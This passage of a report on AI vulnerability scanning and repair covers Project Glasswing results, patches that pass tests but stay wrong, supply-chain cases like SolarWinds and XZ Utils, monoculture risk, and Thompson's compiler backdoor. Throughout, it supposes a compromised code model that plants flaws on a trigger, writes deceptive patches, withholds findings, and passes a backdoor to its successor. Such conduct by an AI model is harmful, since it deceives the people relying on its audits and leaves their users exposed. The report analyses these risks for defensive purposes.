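In Project Glasswing, which found the ten thousand serious vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, about 50 partner organisations use Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), six outside security firms try to reproduce the open-source findings before anyone reports them to the *maintainers*, the people (often volunteers) who look after a project.

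### What the systems have found and repaired

The table uses the operators' own counts. The counts for the DARPA final come from *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, published by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the final. The counts for the open-source part of Glasswing come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| System | Flaws found | Repairs | False reports | Who checked |
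|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 of 63 planted, 18 real | 43 planted, 11 real | No overall rate | The organisers |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | Not given | 72 accepted by open-source projects | Not given | Google's researchers, then maintainers |
| Codex Security, March 2026 | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity in 30 days | Not given | Down by more than half, but no rate given | Not given |
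| Claude Security, May 2026 | Not given | More than 2,100 in three weeks | Not given | Not given |
| Glasswing, open-source part, November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 629 of 5,087 reported | 5.8% of the 6,376 reviewed | Six firms engaged by Anthropic |

Each operator counts something different, so these figures don't show which system is best. Only the DARPA final had a known set of flaws to measure against, and sources report even its results differently. DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of the 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 they found. Zhang and colleagues also report more real flaws than ARPA-H does, counting 25 found and 12 patched.

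Anthropic's false-report rate is the most informative in the table, because outside firms tried to reproduce the findings. They confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. But Anthropic sends them the findings it considers most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 findings. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if somebody had already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 went without the outside firms' review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

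Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, doubts the confirmation rate in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. About five months into the project, he found that Anthropic's public ledger of findings had 247 entries marked as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 marked as fixed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits its details and it reappears under a new code.

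Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more convincing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also describes five findings reported to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. Five reports from one project are too few to overturn a review of 6,376, but they show how a maintainer's idea of a vulnerability can be narrower than a security firm's.

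### Patches that pass the tests

The automatic checks on a patch confirm that the program still builds, the original proof no longer works and the existing tests pass. Suppose the payment company's agent fixes the balance check by ignoring any refund request identical to one that has just arrived. The proof sent two identical requests, so it now fails, and the tests pass because nobody wrote one for simultaneous refunds. But a shop could still send requests for €30 and €31 at the same moment and receive both refunds.

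Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the 63 planted flaws from the DARPA final, with a working proof of each, to Claude Code and to a simple agent built for security repairs. Two independent reviewers then read the patches that passed every automatic check.

Claude Code produced a passing patch for 53 of the flaws, but the reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of those (38%). The security agent produced a passing patch for 57, and the reviewers found no correct patch for 26 of those (46%). Each agent had three runs at every flaw, and a flaw counted as repaired if any run produced a correct patch, so an agent with a single run would probably have repaired fewer.

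Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could repeat. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges, and no test checked for this. A few introduced new bugs, including one that made part of a program unreachable.

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Some of the full systems in the final also did better. The winner got 83.8% of its submitted patches right and another team got 100%, but two teams got only 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because they sent bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs, fuzz the repaired program or have a model criticise the patch. The team with the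 perfect score fuzzed for five minutes after each repair, though Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws it happened to patch also helped.

In other studies, repairs also added flaws. Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tried four ways of making five models write safer code. All four could eliminate one well-known database flaw, but the changes often introduced other weaknesses, especially in code meant to check user input. They judged the results with a conventional scanner, and much of the "fixed" code seems to have been written from scratch, so the study is weaker evidence about patches to existing programs. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites a more relevant study, in which GPT-4o often added vulnerabilities to safe code when researchers asked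 it to fix its own bugs.

These were presumably all honest mistakes, but like forgotten ownership checks, they would give an attacker good cover. A compromised model could write a patch that defeats the proof but deliberately leaves a second route open. Everyone else would think the flaw was fixed and look elsewhere.

### Less scrutiny for an urgent repair

A new feature can usually wait until someone has time to read the code. But when a report shows that any shop can withdraw too much money, and includes a script that proves it and a patch ready to merge, the payment company is under pressure to act the same day. Because the report is true, the patch is also easier to trust. If Mada's altered model had written the patch, it would fix the flaw and also add a line that the fix doesn't need.

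None of the studies above tested whether people review security patches less carefully, so this risk is an inference from reviewers' incentives. Anthropic advises software developers to release security fixes as quickly as possible, and advises network operators to spend less time testing them. That is sensible when attackers may find the flaw soon, but it leaves less time to notice a bad patch. The number of patches adds to the pressure. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

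The DARPA final had similar incentives. A patch submitted at the last minute earned half as many points as an immediate one, while a team that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost only 6% of its score for that challenge. A maintainer would probably penalize a wrong patch much more heavily.

Open-source projects also have a history of trusting people who offer help. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) points to the contributor known as Jia Tan, who tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. An auditing service that had already made thousands of genuine findings would have a better reputation than almost any individual.

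Most security patches are short, which makes them easier to review. Livshits cites a collection in which most fixes changed one or two lines, few enough for a reviewer to ask what each line is for. Review is harder when an agent rewrites code in bulk. For example, Google used CodeMender to add protective annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library, to rule out a class of memory errors. That work was not urgent, so people could take their time reviewing it.

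### Findings that nobody reports

An auditor can also do harm without changing any code. Suppose the payment company's scanner finds both the faulty balance check and the missing ownership check, but reports only the first. The company receives an accurate report and a sound patch, and its program is safer than before. Comparing the old and new code would reveal nothing wrong, because the ownership check is missing from both.

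An attacker who had trained the model to overlook missing ownership checks would know to look for that flaw at every company that used the model. The model would not need to send any messages. A dishonest employee of the auditing service, or an intruder with access to the queue, could get a similar result by deleting a finding before the customer saw it.

It would be very hard to show that anyone had withheld the finding on purpose. Livshits argues that an automated search's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because large programs have too many possible paths to explore. For the same reason, the failure is weak evidence of dishonesty. The teams in the DARPA final missed nine of the 63 planted flaws between them, but the organisers knew this only because they had a list of the flaws, which the payment company does not have. If the model had built and run a proof,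 the proof might appear in the logs, but a model can recognise a missing check just by reading the code.

A withheld finding is most likely to come to light when somebody else finds the same flaw. VulnCheck describes a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. The long queue for human review probably explains these delays, and there is no sign that Anthropic deliberately held any of the findings back. But if a second auditor keeps finding serious flaws that the first has not reported, the customer has a reason to investigate.

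Anthropic's ledger offers some protection against findings disappearing later. For each entry, the company publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so after publishing one it can't quietly drop the finding or deny having had it. However, the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, compared with 37,966 candidates, and neither count includes flaws that the model never mentioned.

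### A store of other people's weaknesses

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic refuses to release details of its findings and expects the public to trust it. Some of the secrecy is justified because users need time to update their software before a flaw becomes public. In the software industry, the finder usually publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. But until then, the auditor holds a growing collection of ways to break into other people's software.

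By 2 November, Anthropic had told maintainers about 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no patch. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest will be duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says many are real and it doesn't yet have the capacity to report them. A finding's full record includes the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it. Someone who stole the records would have instructions for attacking hundreds of projects, even if the model was honest and every patch it wrote was sound.

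Auditing services for businesses hold the same kind of information about private code, which outsiders can't search. None of the breaches described earlier is known to have exposed an auditor's findings, but the theft of Cursor's session records shows how an attacker could reach such files through a supplier. At Glasswing, the six outside firms also handle findings, and a breach at one of them could expose whatever it was working on.

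A stolen list of flaws becomes less valuable as people patch them. It would also be less valuable if attackers could easily find the same flaws themselves, and Anthropic expects several other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Even then, a thief would save the cost of the search and avoid most of the false leads. An auditor can reduce the danger by reporting flaws sooner, but the maintainers then have to deal with them.

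### When repair is too slow

Many maintainers can't keep up with the reports, and some have asked Anthropic to send them more slowly because they need more time to design patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. From then until 2 November, the totals rose by about 21 reports and three patches a day. Anthropic may miss some patches that projects release without an announcement, but probably not enough to close that gap. It said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes unpatched flaws.

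Repair goes faster where an organisation has staff to do it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic similarly attributes the 2,100 repairs made with Claude Security to customers fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers.

Checking a model's patch now takes more work than writing it. Patches in the DARPA final took 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and each successful task cost about $152. Zhang and colleagues spent about $341 on model fees for the patches in their test, and their reviewers then needed two person-weeks to check them. A volunteer with a few hours a week for a project can't do that much checking for every report.

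Users remain exposed until a flaw is patched. One flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. That flaw now has a patch, but for those that don't, the realistic alternative to a model's imperfect patch may be no patch for months.

An invented example shows how strong the case for speed can be. Suppose a project has 100 patches waiting and can properly review five a week. The last patch will wait 20 weeks and the average one about 10.5, so the flaws will stay open for a total of 1,050 weeks. If the project merged everything at once and 38 of the patches were bad, as in the Claude Code test, those 38 flaws would have to stay open for about 28 weeks each to do as much harm. The comparison favors review by assuming that it catches every bad patch. It also favors merging at once,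 because it ignores new bugs the patches introduce and the fact that a published patch shows attackers where to look, which is dangerous if the patch is incomplete.

The calculation also assumes an honest model. A backdoor hidden in one of the 100 patches could do more harm than many ordinary flaws. The payment company could take a middle course by merging the balance-check patch today, releasing it in stages, and keeping the finding open until someone who did not rely on the model's explanation has tried to get around the fix.

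## How one fault reaches many organisations

The missing ownership check could spread beyond the payment company in two ways. Other companies that use the same compromised model may get the same flaw in their own programs. And if the payment company publishes code that contains the flaw, such as a component that connects online shops to its service, everyone who installs it gets the flaw too, even if they never use an AI model.

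### From one model to many installations

The number of flawed installations in a year depends on five quantities:

reach = N × k × a × (1 − f) × d

N organisations use the compromised model. In each one, the trigger appears and the model plants a flaw an average of k times a year. Reviewers accept a share a of the flawed changes, and testers find a share f of those before release. An average of d other organisations install each flawed release.

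Nobody has measured these quantities for a real compromise, so the values here are invented. Suppose 1,000 organisations each give the model 2,000 tasks a year, the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, and the model plants a flaw every time. Then k is 0.2, and the model writes 200 flawed changes a year. The table shows what happens to those changes under three sets of checks, assuming each release goes to 50 other organisations on average.

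| | Ordinary checks | Compromised model is the only check | Strong outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Testers find before release | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Flawed releases | 120 | 200 | 10 |
| Flawed installations | 6,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

Compared with ordinary checks, letting the model check itself makes things worse by two thirds. Compared with strong outside checks, it makes them 20 times worse. (An organisation that installs three flawed components counts three times.)

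The average of 50 outside users per program could mean that every program has 50, or that one program in 1,000 has 50,000 and the rest have none. In the second case, 120 flawed releases would include a popular program only about 11% of the time. In most years, no outsiders would be harmed, but a bad year would affect 50,000 organisations. An attacker can improve those odds by choosing a trigger that appears only in a popular project, as Mada did with his altered models. The number of organisations using the model then hardly matters, as long as that project's maintainers are among them.

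Planting more flaws to reach more organisations also raises the attacker's risk of detection. If each released flaw has a 1% chance of being exposed as deliberate within a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 10% for 10 flaws and 70% for 120. One exposure could lead people to check everything else the model had written. A patient attacker might therefore plant far fewer flaws than the model's popularity would allow.

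### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The SolarWinds attackers were selective in this way. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, reports in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that they entered the company's network as early as January 2019, and that the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers put a backdoor into a genuine version of Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring and management product.

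SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had installed the altered version, according to a company filing quoted by Paganini (2020) in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. It later estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor to break into fewer than 100 of those customers, The Record reported in *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. The victims included nine US federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

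Even so, the attackers eventually targeted a security company, FireEye, which discovered the altered updates while investigating the breach, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. The discovery came in December 2020, and the attackers had been using the backdoor since early that year.

SolarWinds sent its customers the same product, Orion, so once FireEye had found the backdoor, everyone else knew what to look for. A compromised code model could write a different version of the flaw for each customer. After one version was found, the other customers would know only that any of the model's code might be affected. But the payment company can read every line its model writes, whereas Orion's customers bought a finished product and had little chance to inspect how it was made.

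The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years winning the trust of a single project. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor called Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of Google's automatic testing service to receive its bug reports for the project. Jia Tan could then write code, approve other people's changes and receive the warnings, a position much like that of the payment company's model.

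The backdoor went into a release in February 2024. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in test files, and the script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a software developer, published a warning 34 days later. By then the backdoor had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which releases updates continuously, and test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* concludes that Freund apparently caught it before anyone could use it.

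Differences between Linux distributions also limited the damage. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified their remote-login software in the way the backdoor required, so the attack did not expose every distribution that used the compromised component. Nobody had planned this as a defence against Jia Tan.

A popular code model would not need two years to win a project's trust, because developers on thousands of projects already accept its work. But Jia Tan could react to events. When a testing tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor, Jia Tan published a misleading fix and then a working one within five days. A backdoor in a model's weights can't adapt like that unless the attacker can alter the model again.

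### One model or five

If 1,000 organisations all use one model that has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and a compromise affects every user (the worst case), an average of 10 organisations are affected a year. That average comes from all 1,000 being affected in about one year in 100, and none in the other 99. If the organisations were split evenly among five models, each with its own 1% chance and no shared causes, the average would still be 10 a year. Compromises would happen more often, in about one year in 20, but each would affect only 200 organisations.

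| | One model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number affected per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that anyone is affected | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that at least 400 are affected | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are affected | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

The 4.9% is 1 − 0.99⁵, and the last figure is 0.01⁵. Spreading the organisations out makes small disasters more common and a total one almost impossible, but does not change the average.

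The payment company has no reason to care whether there is one model or five, because its own risk is 1% either way. A financial regulator would prefer five, since customers can move to another payment company if 200 fail but not if all 1,000 do. An insurer would probably agree. Harm may also grow faster than the number of victims, because they all need the same few specialists at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of victims, the average harm with five models is about a fifth of the harm with one.

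But some people would prefer a single model. Suppose a government agency gives the same secret documents to all 1,000 organisations, so that a break-in at any of them exposes everything. Using five models instead of one would make that exposure almost five times as likely.

The comparison also assumes that all five suppliers are equally secure. If the market leader has a 1% risk of compromise and each of five smaller suppliers has a 3% risk, spreading organisations across the smaller suppliers raises the average number affected from 10 to 30. But the leader might be a more attractive target because compromising it gives an attacker access to more victims. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

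The assumption that the models' risks are independent is more doubtful. A poisoned web page could end up in several developers' training data, and models can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to an attack. A gateway such as LiteLLM may carry requests to all five models, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to compromise any of them. In the next table, each model's total risk stays at 1%, but part of that risk comes from causes that affect all five together.

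| Share of each model's risk that is common to all five | Chance that anyone is affected | Chance that all 1,000 are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even a small common risk accounts for most of the chance of a total failure. If 10% of the risk is common, that chance is ten million times higher than if none is, though only a tenth of the chance with one model. Adding a sixth or seventh supplier would barely change it. Reducing it further would require finding and removing the shared causes.

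### CrowdStrike and simultaneous failure

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers at many large organisations, sent out a faulty update. The update was available for only 78 minutes but crashed more than eight million machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike had released it relying on tests run in March. Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* describes how the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

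The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker, and the damage was obvious within minutes. A planted vulnerability would enter different programs on different days and leave them all working. Companies hit by the CrowdStrike failure also knew what fault to repair, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). If a code model had planted flaws for a year, its customers could not remove them by withdrawing one update.

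The CrowdStrike crash is a closer comparison for a model that suddenly stops working, but it still exaggerates the danger. The crash stopped the machines that ran the business, whereas if the payment company's coding agent goes down, its developers lose a tool while refunds continue.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Most personal computers ran Windows, so a malicious program that exploited one Windows flaw could spread from machine to machine across most of the world. They also said that Microsoft had tied its products together to keep customers, which made the software more complicated and therefore harder to secure. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

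If a code model were compromised, each company would get the flaw directly from the supplier they share, not from another company. The flaws may also differ enough that an attacker would have to exploit them one at a time.

Critics of the monoculture argument object that variety is expensive. A company with three operating systems has to train staff on all three and keep them all up to date, and an intruder may need to break only the weakest. Two or three suppliers are also far less diverse than a natural population, so a well-funded attacker could prepare for each of them. And a dominant supplier can afford a better security team. These objections are fairly strong for a single company, which pays for the variety and gets little of the benefit, but weaker for a regulator whose main concern is that everyone could fail at once.

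The CrowdStrike outage offers some support to both sides. Machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* confirms, so organisations with a mixture of systems could keep some of them running. But only about 1% of Windows machines crashed, so a rule that capped each product at half the market would not have applied to CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike was important because of which organisations used it, and the same could be true of a code model that had a small share of the market but was popular with banks.

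Geer and colleagues were concerned with disasters, but in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing one system can lead to worse results even when nothing goes wrong. In their model of hiring, companies choose in random order from the same applicants. Each company can use either its own recruiter or a more accurate program that gives every company the same ranking. Under some conditions, each company does better with the program whatever the others do, but the companies make better hires overall if they all use their own recruiters.

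In an invented example, two companies each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A hiring program ranks the good applicant first 65% of the time, and second or third equally often otherwise. A recruiter ranks them first 55% of the time, with the rest also split equally between second and third. If both companies use the program, they hire its top two choices, which include the good applicant 82.5% of the time. If they use separate recruiters, one of the companies hires the good applicant 84.8% of the time, because the second recruiter judges independently and may spot someone the first overlooked. Yet either company would improve its own chances by switching to the program.

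The hiring argument doesn't fit code models well, because one company's use of a model doesn't leave less of it for the next. It fits better when companies all scan the same open-source component. Each would sensibly choose the best scanner, but if they all chose the same one, they would all tend to overlook the same flaws. If that scanner is sufficiently better than the alternatives, though, they are still better off sharing it. In the hiring example, employers do better with the shared program once it ranks the good applicant first more than about 70% of the time.

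### Does each model repeat its own mistakes?

A model that tends to make the same mistakes in everyone's code can accidentally make many organisations vulnerable at once. An attacker who learned what those mistakes were could look for them in every program the model had written, without having to compromise the model itself.

Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training and tools for governing AI-written code, claims that every model has its own repeatable "security fingerprint". In July 2026 it reported on 1,760 complete programs written by 16 models, which averaged 15 confirmed vulnerabilities each. Its announcement doesn't cover how reliably someone could tell the models apart by their flaws. One weakness, writing sensitive information into log files, accounted for 8,543 findings, roughly a third of the total, which suggests that the models have a lot in common. Which model was most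 secure varied with the programming language and framework, so a model's habits probably also depend on the task.

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found that code from different AI models had many of the same types of flaw. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three office tasks, such as sending emails from a list, and had Claude Code review the nine resulting scripts. Of the 17 types of flaw it reported, nine appeared in code from all three models and only three were unique to one.

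That study is very small, and its design makes the models look more alike than they may be. Kahn and Hastings told Claude Code to list no more than five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five every time, so the totals could hardly differ. All three models also had the same reviewer, whose habits affect which flaws appear in the results. No person checked the findings independently.

The two studies can both be right if models make the same kinds of mistakes in different proportions. The overlap matters more for the payment company's attacker. If most models omit ownership checks, splitting 1,000 companies among five models does little to stop someone who searches all 1,000 for that mistake. Splitting them does more against a planted flaw, which would appear only in code from the compromised model.

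### When the model disappears

A model can also become unavailable with little warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

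The suspension probably did limited harm, because few companies could have come to depend on a model in three days. *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic's other models remained available. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from the law firm Steptoe, advises businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

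A second supplier might not have offered an equivalent model, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Companies with separate staff, data and computers can still answer to the same government. A customer that wanted protection from this would need a supplier in another country or an open-weight model it could run itself.

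Fable 5 was suspended because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic says this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It nevertheless trained a new filter to block the technique, and acknowledges that harmless coding requests are now blocked more often. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. A different model could therefore do part of the payment company's audit even if the company kept the same scanner subscription.

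Suppliers also withdraw for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, after SpaceX had bought the editor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service.

The cutoff never happened. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Even without a deal, developers could have paid OpenAI directly and kept using its models in the editor. But for three months, companies that relied on the arrangement had to plan for its end because of a dispute they had no part in.

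Most model withdrawals are routine. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models for software developers on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Requests to the old models then return an error instead of going to a newer model, and versions that customers have specially trained stop working on the same day. Six months is enough time to switch, but the payment company would lose some of its evidence that the model was trustworthy, because a year of good work by GPT-5 does little to show that nobody has tampered with its replacement.

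Technical outages happen without warning. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file that had grown too large for its software to handle. A company with contracts for both models could have lost access to both for a few hours.

Without a shared cause like that, a second supplier greatly reduces the risk of an outage. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, both are unavailable at once only 0.01% of the time. But a second supplier doesn't protect against tampering. If a company lets both models write its code without improving its checks, an attacker can target either model.

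### What supplier rules require

European law has begun to address dependence on technology suppliers, though it was not designed with code models in mind. Since September 2025, EU rules have let customers leave a cloud provider on two months' notice and take their data with them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover access to an AI model, and that they do not protect customers whose provider stops serving them, only those who choose to leave.

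The payment company would have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. The company must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Before it relies on a supplier for a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. Its contract for such a function must set notice periods, allow inspections and provide for a transition during which the supplier keeps the service running. The company must also have a tested exit plan.

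These duties would help with a dispute like the one over Cursor, but less with the Fable 5 suspension, because a contract can't oblige a supplier to ignore a government order. They also apply in full only if the coding agent supports a critical or important function. The company could argue that it doesn't, since payments continue when the agent is down. That argument is weaker if the agent also repairs urgent security holes, and it doesn't account for tampering.

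EU authorities can also designate suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector and supervise them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Only the authorities could see how many companies depend on the same code model, because they collect the companies' registers. Each of a thousand payment companies could correctly conclude that it could replace its model within a month, without knowing that the other 999 used the same one. But a company that buys its model through a cloud service or code editor may have listed only that service or editor in its register.

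## When a model helps to build its successor

The payment company will have to replace its coding model periodically, if only because providers withdraw old ones. A backdoor in the old model's weights might survive the change, even though the new model has new weights, because developers now use their existing models to write training code, produce training data and grade the next model's answers. A compromised model could influence its successor through any of these tasks. Programmers faced the same problem with compilers decades ago and eventually found a good test for it, but the test depends on features of compilers that models lack.

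### Thompson's compiler

A *compiler* translates *source code*, the text that programmers write and read, into an *executable*, the file that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use each version to build the next. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how this practice could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, first added code to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translated Unix's login program, this code inserted a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the source would have noticed the addition, so he wrote a second addition that inserted both into the new version whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself.

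Thompson then compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both additions from the source. The source code of the login program and of the compiler was now clean. But whenever anyone built a new compiler from that clean source, the old executable put both additions back.

Thompson compared this to an innocent case. The first time a programmer adds a symbol for the vertical tab to the compiler, the source code must give the character's number, 11. After one compilation the programmer can remove the number, because the executable contains it and will copy it into every later version. He called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen."

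Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes that cites online posts, says that a programmer noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that fixing the growth accidentally stopped the attack from copying itself into new compilers. Even in that account, a bug in Thompson's code exposed the attack, and reading the source would not have revealed it.

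### Wheeler's test with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler's answer is *diverse double-compiling*, an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, compiler A is supposed to have compiled itself from source code S. The tester needs a second compiler, T, with a different origin.

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but Thompson's compiler would pass.
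2. Compile S with T. Call the result X. It will look very different from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
3. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If c(S, T) means the result of compiling S with T, the test is whether

A = c(S, c(S, T))

The second compilation makes an exact comparison possible. If A has not been tampered with, A and X are two translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same file from the same input. If A contains Thompson's additions, Y will lack them because A played no part in making it, and the files will differ.

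The most important assumption is that T does not share the attack. T can be slow or old, or even contain attacks on other programs, as long as nothing in it corrupts these two compilations. Wheeler suggests using a compiler from an unrelated project, or one that is older than A and so unlikely to contain an attack aimed at A.

The compiler must also produce identical output from identical input. A date stamp or a random number in the file would spoil the comparison, which is one reason programmers work on reproducible builds of ordinary software. T must handle the language in the way S requires. Somebody still has to read the source, because a match shows only that the executable contains nothing that isn't in the source.

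In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) proved that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one. Wheeler also warned about a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into the source of one version and removes it from the next. If the affected version builds the next one, the attack continues in the executable. Testers therefore need to check every version.

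### How much of the building models do

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much a model contributes to AI development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, where a model does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

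Anthropic calculated the 26% itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined a related question from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's researchers still used models mainly as assistants. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

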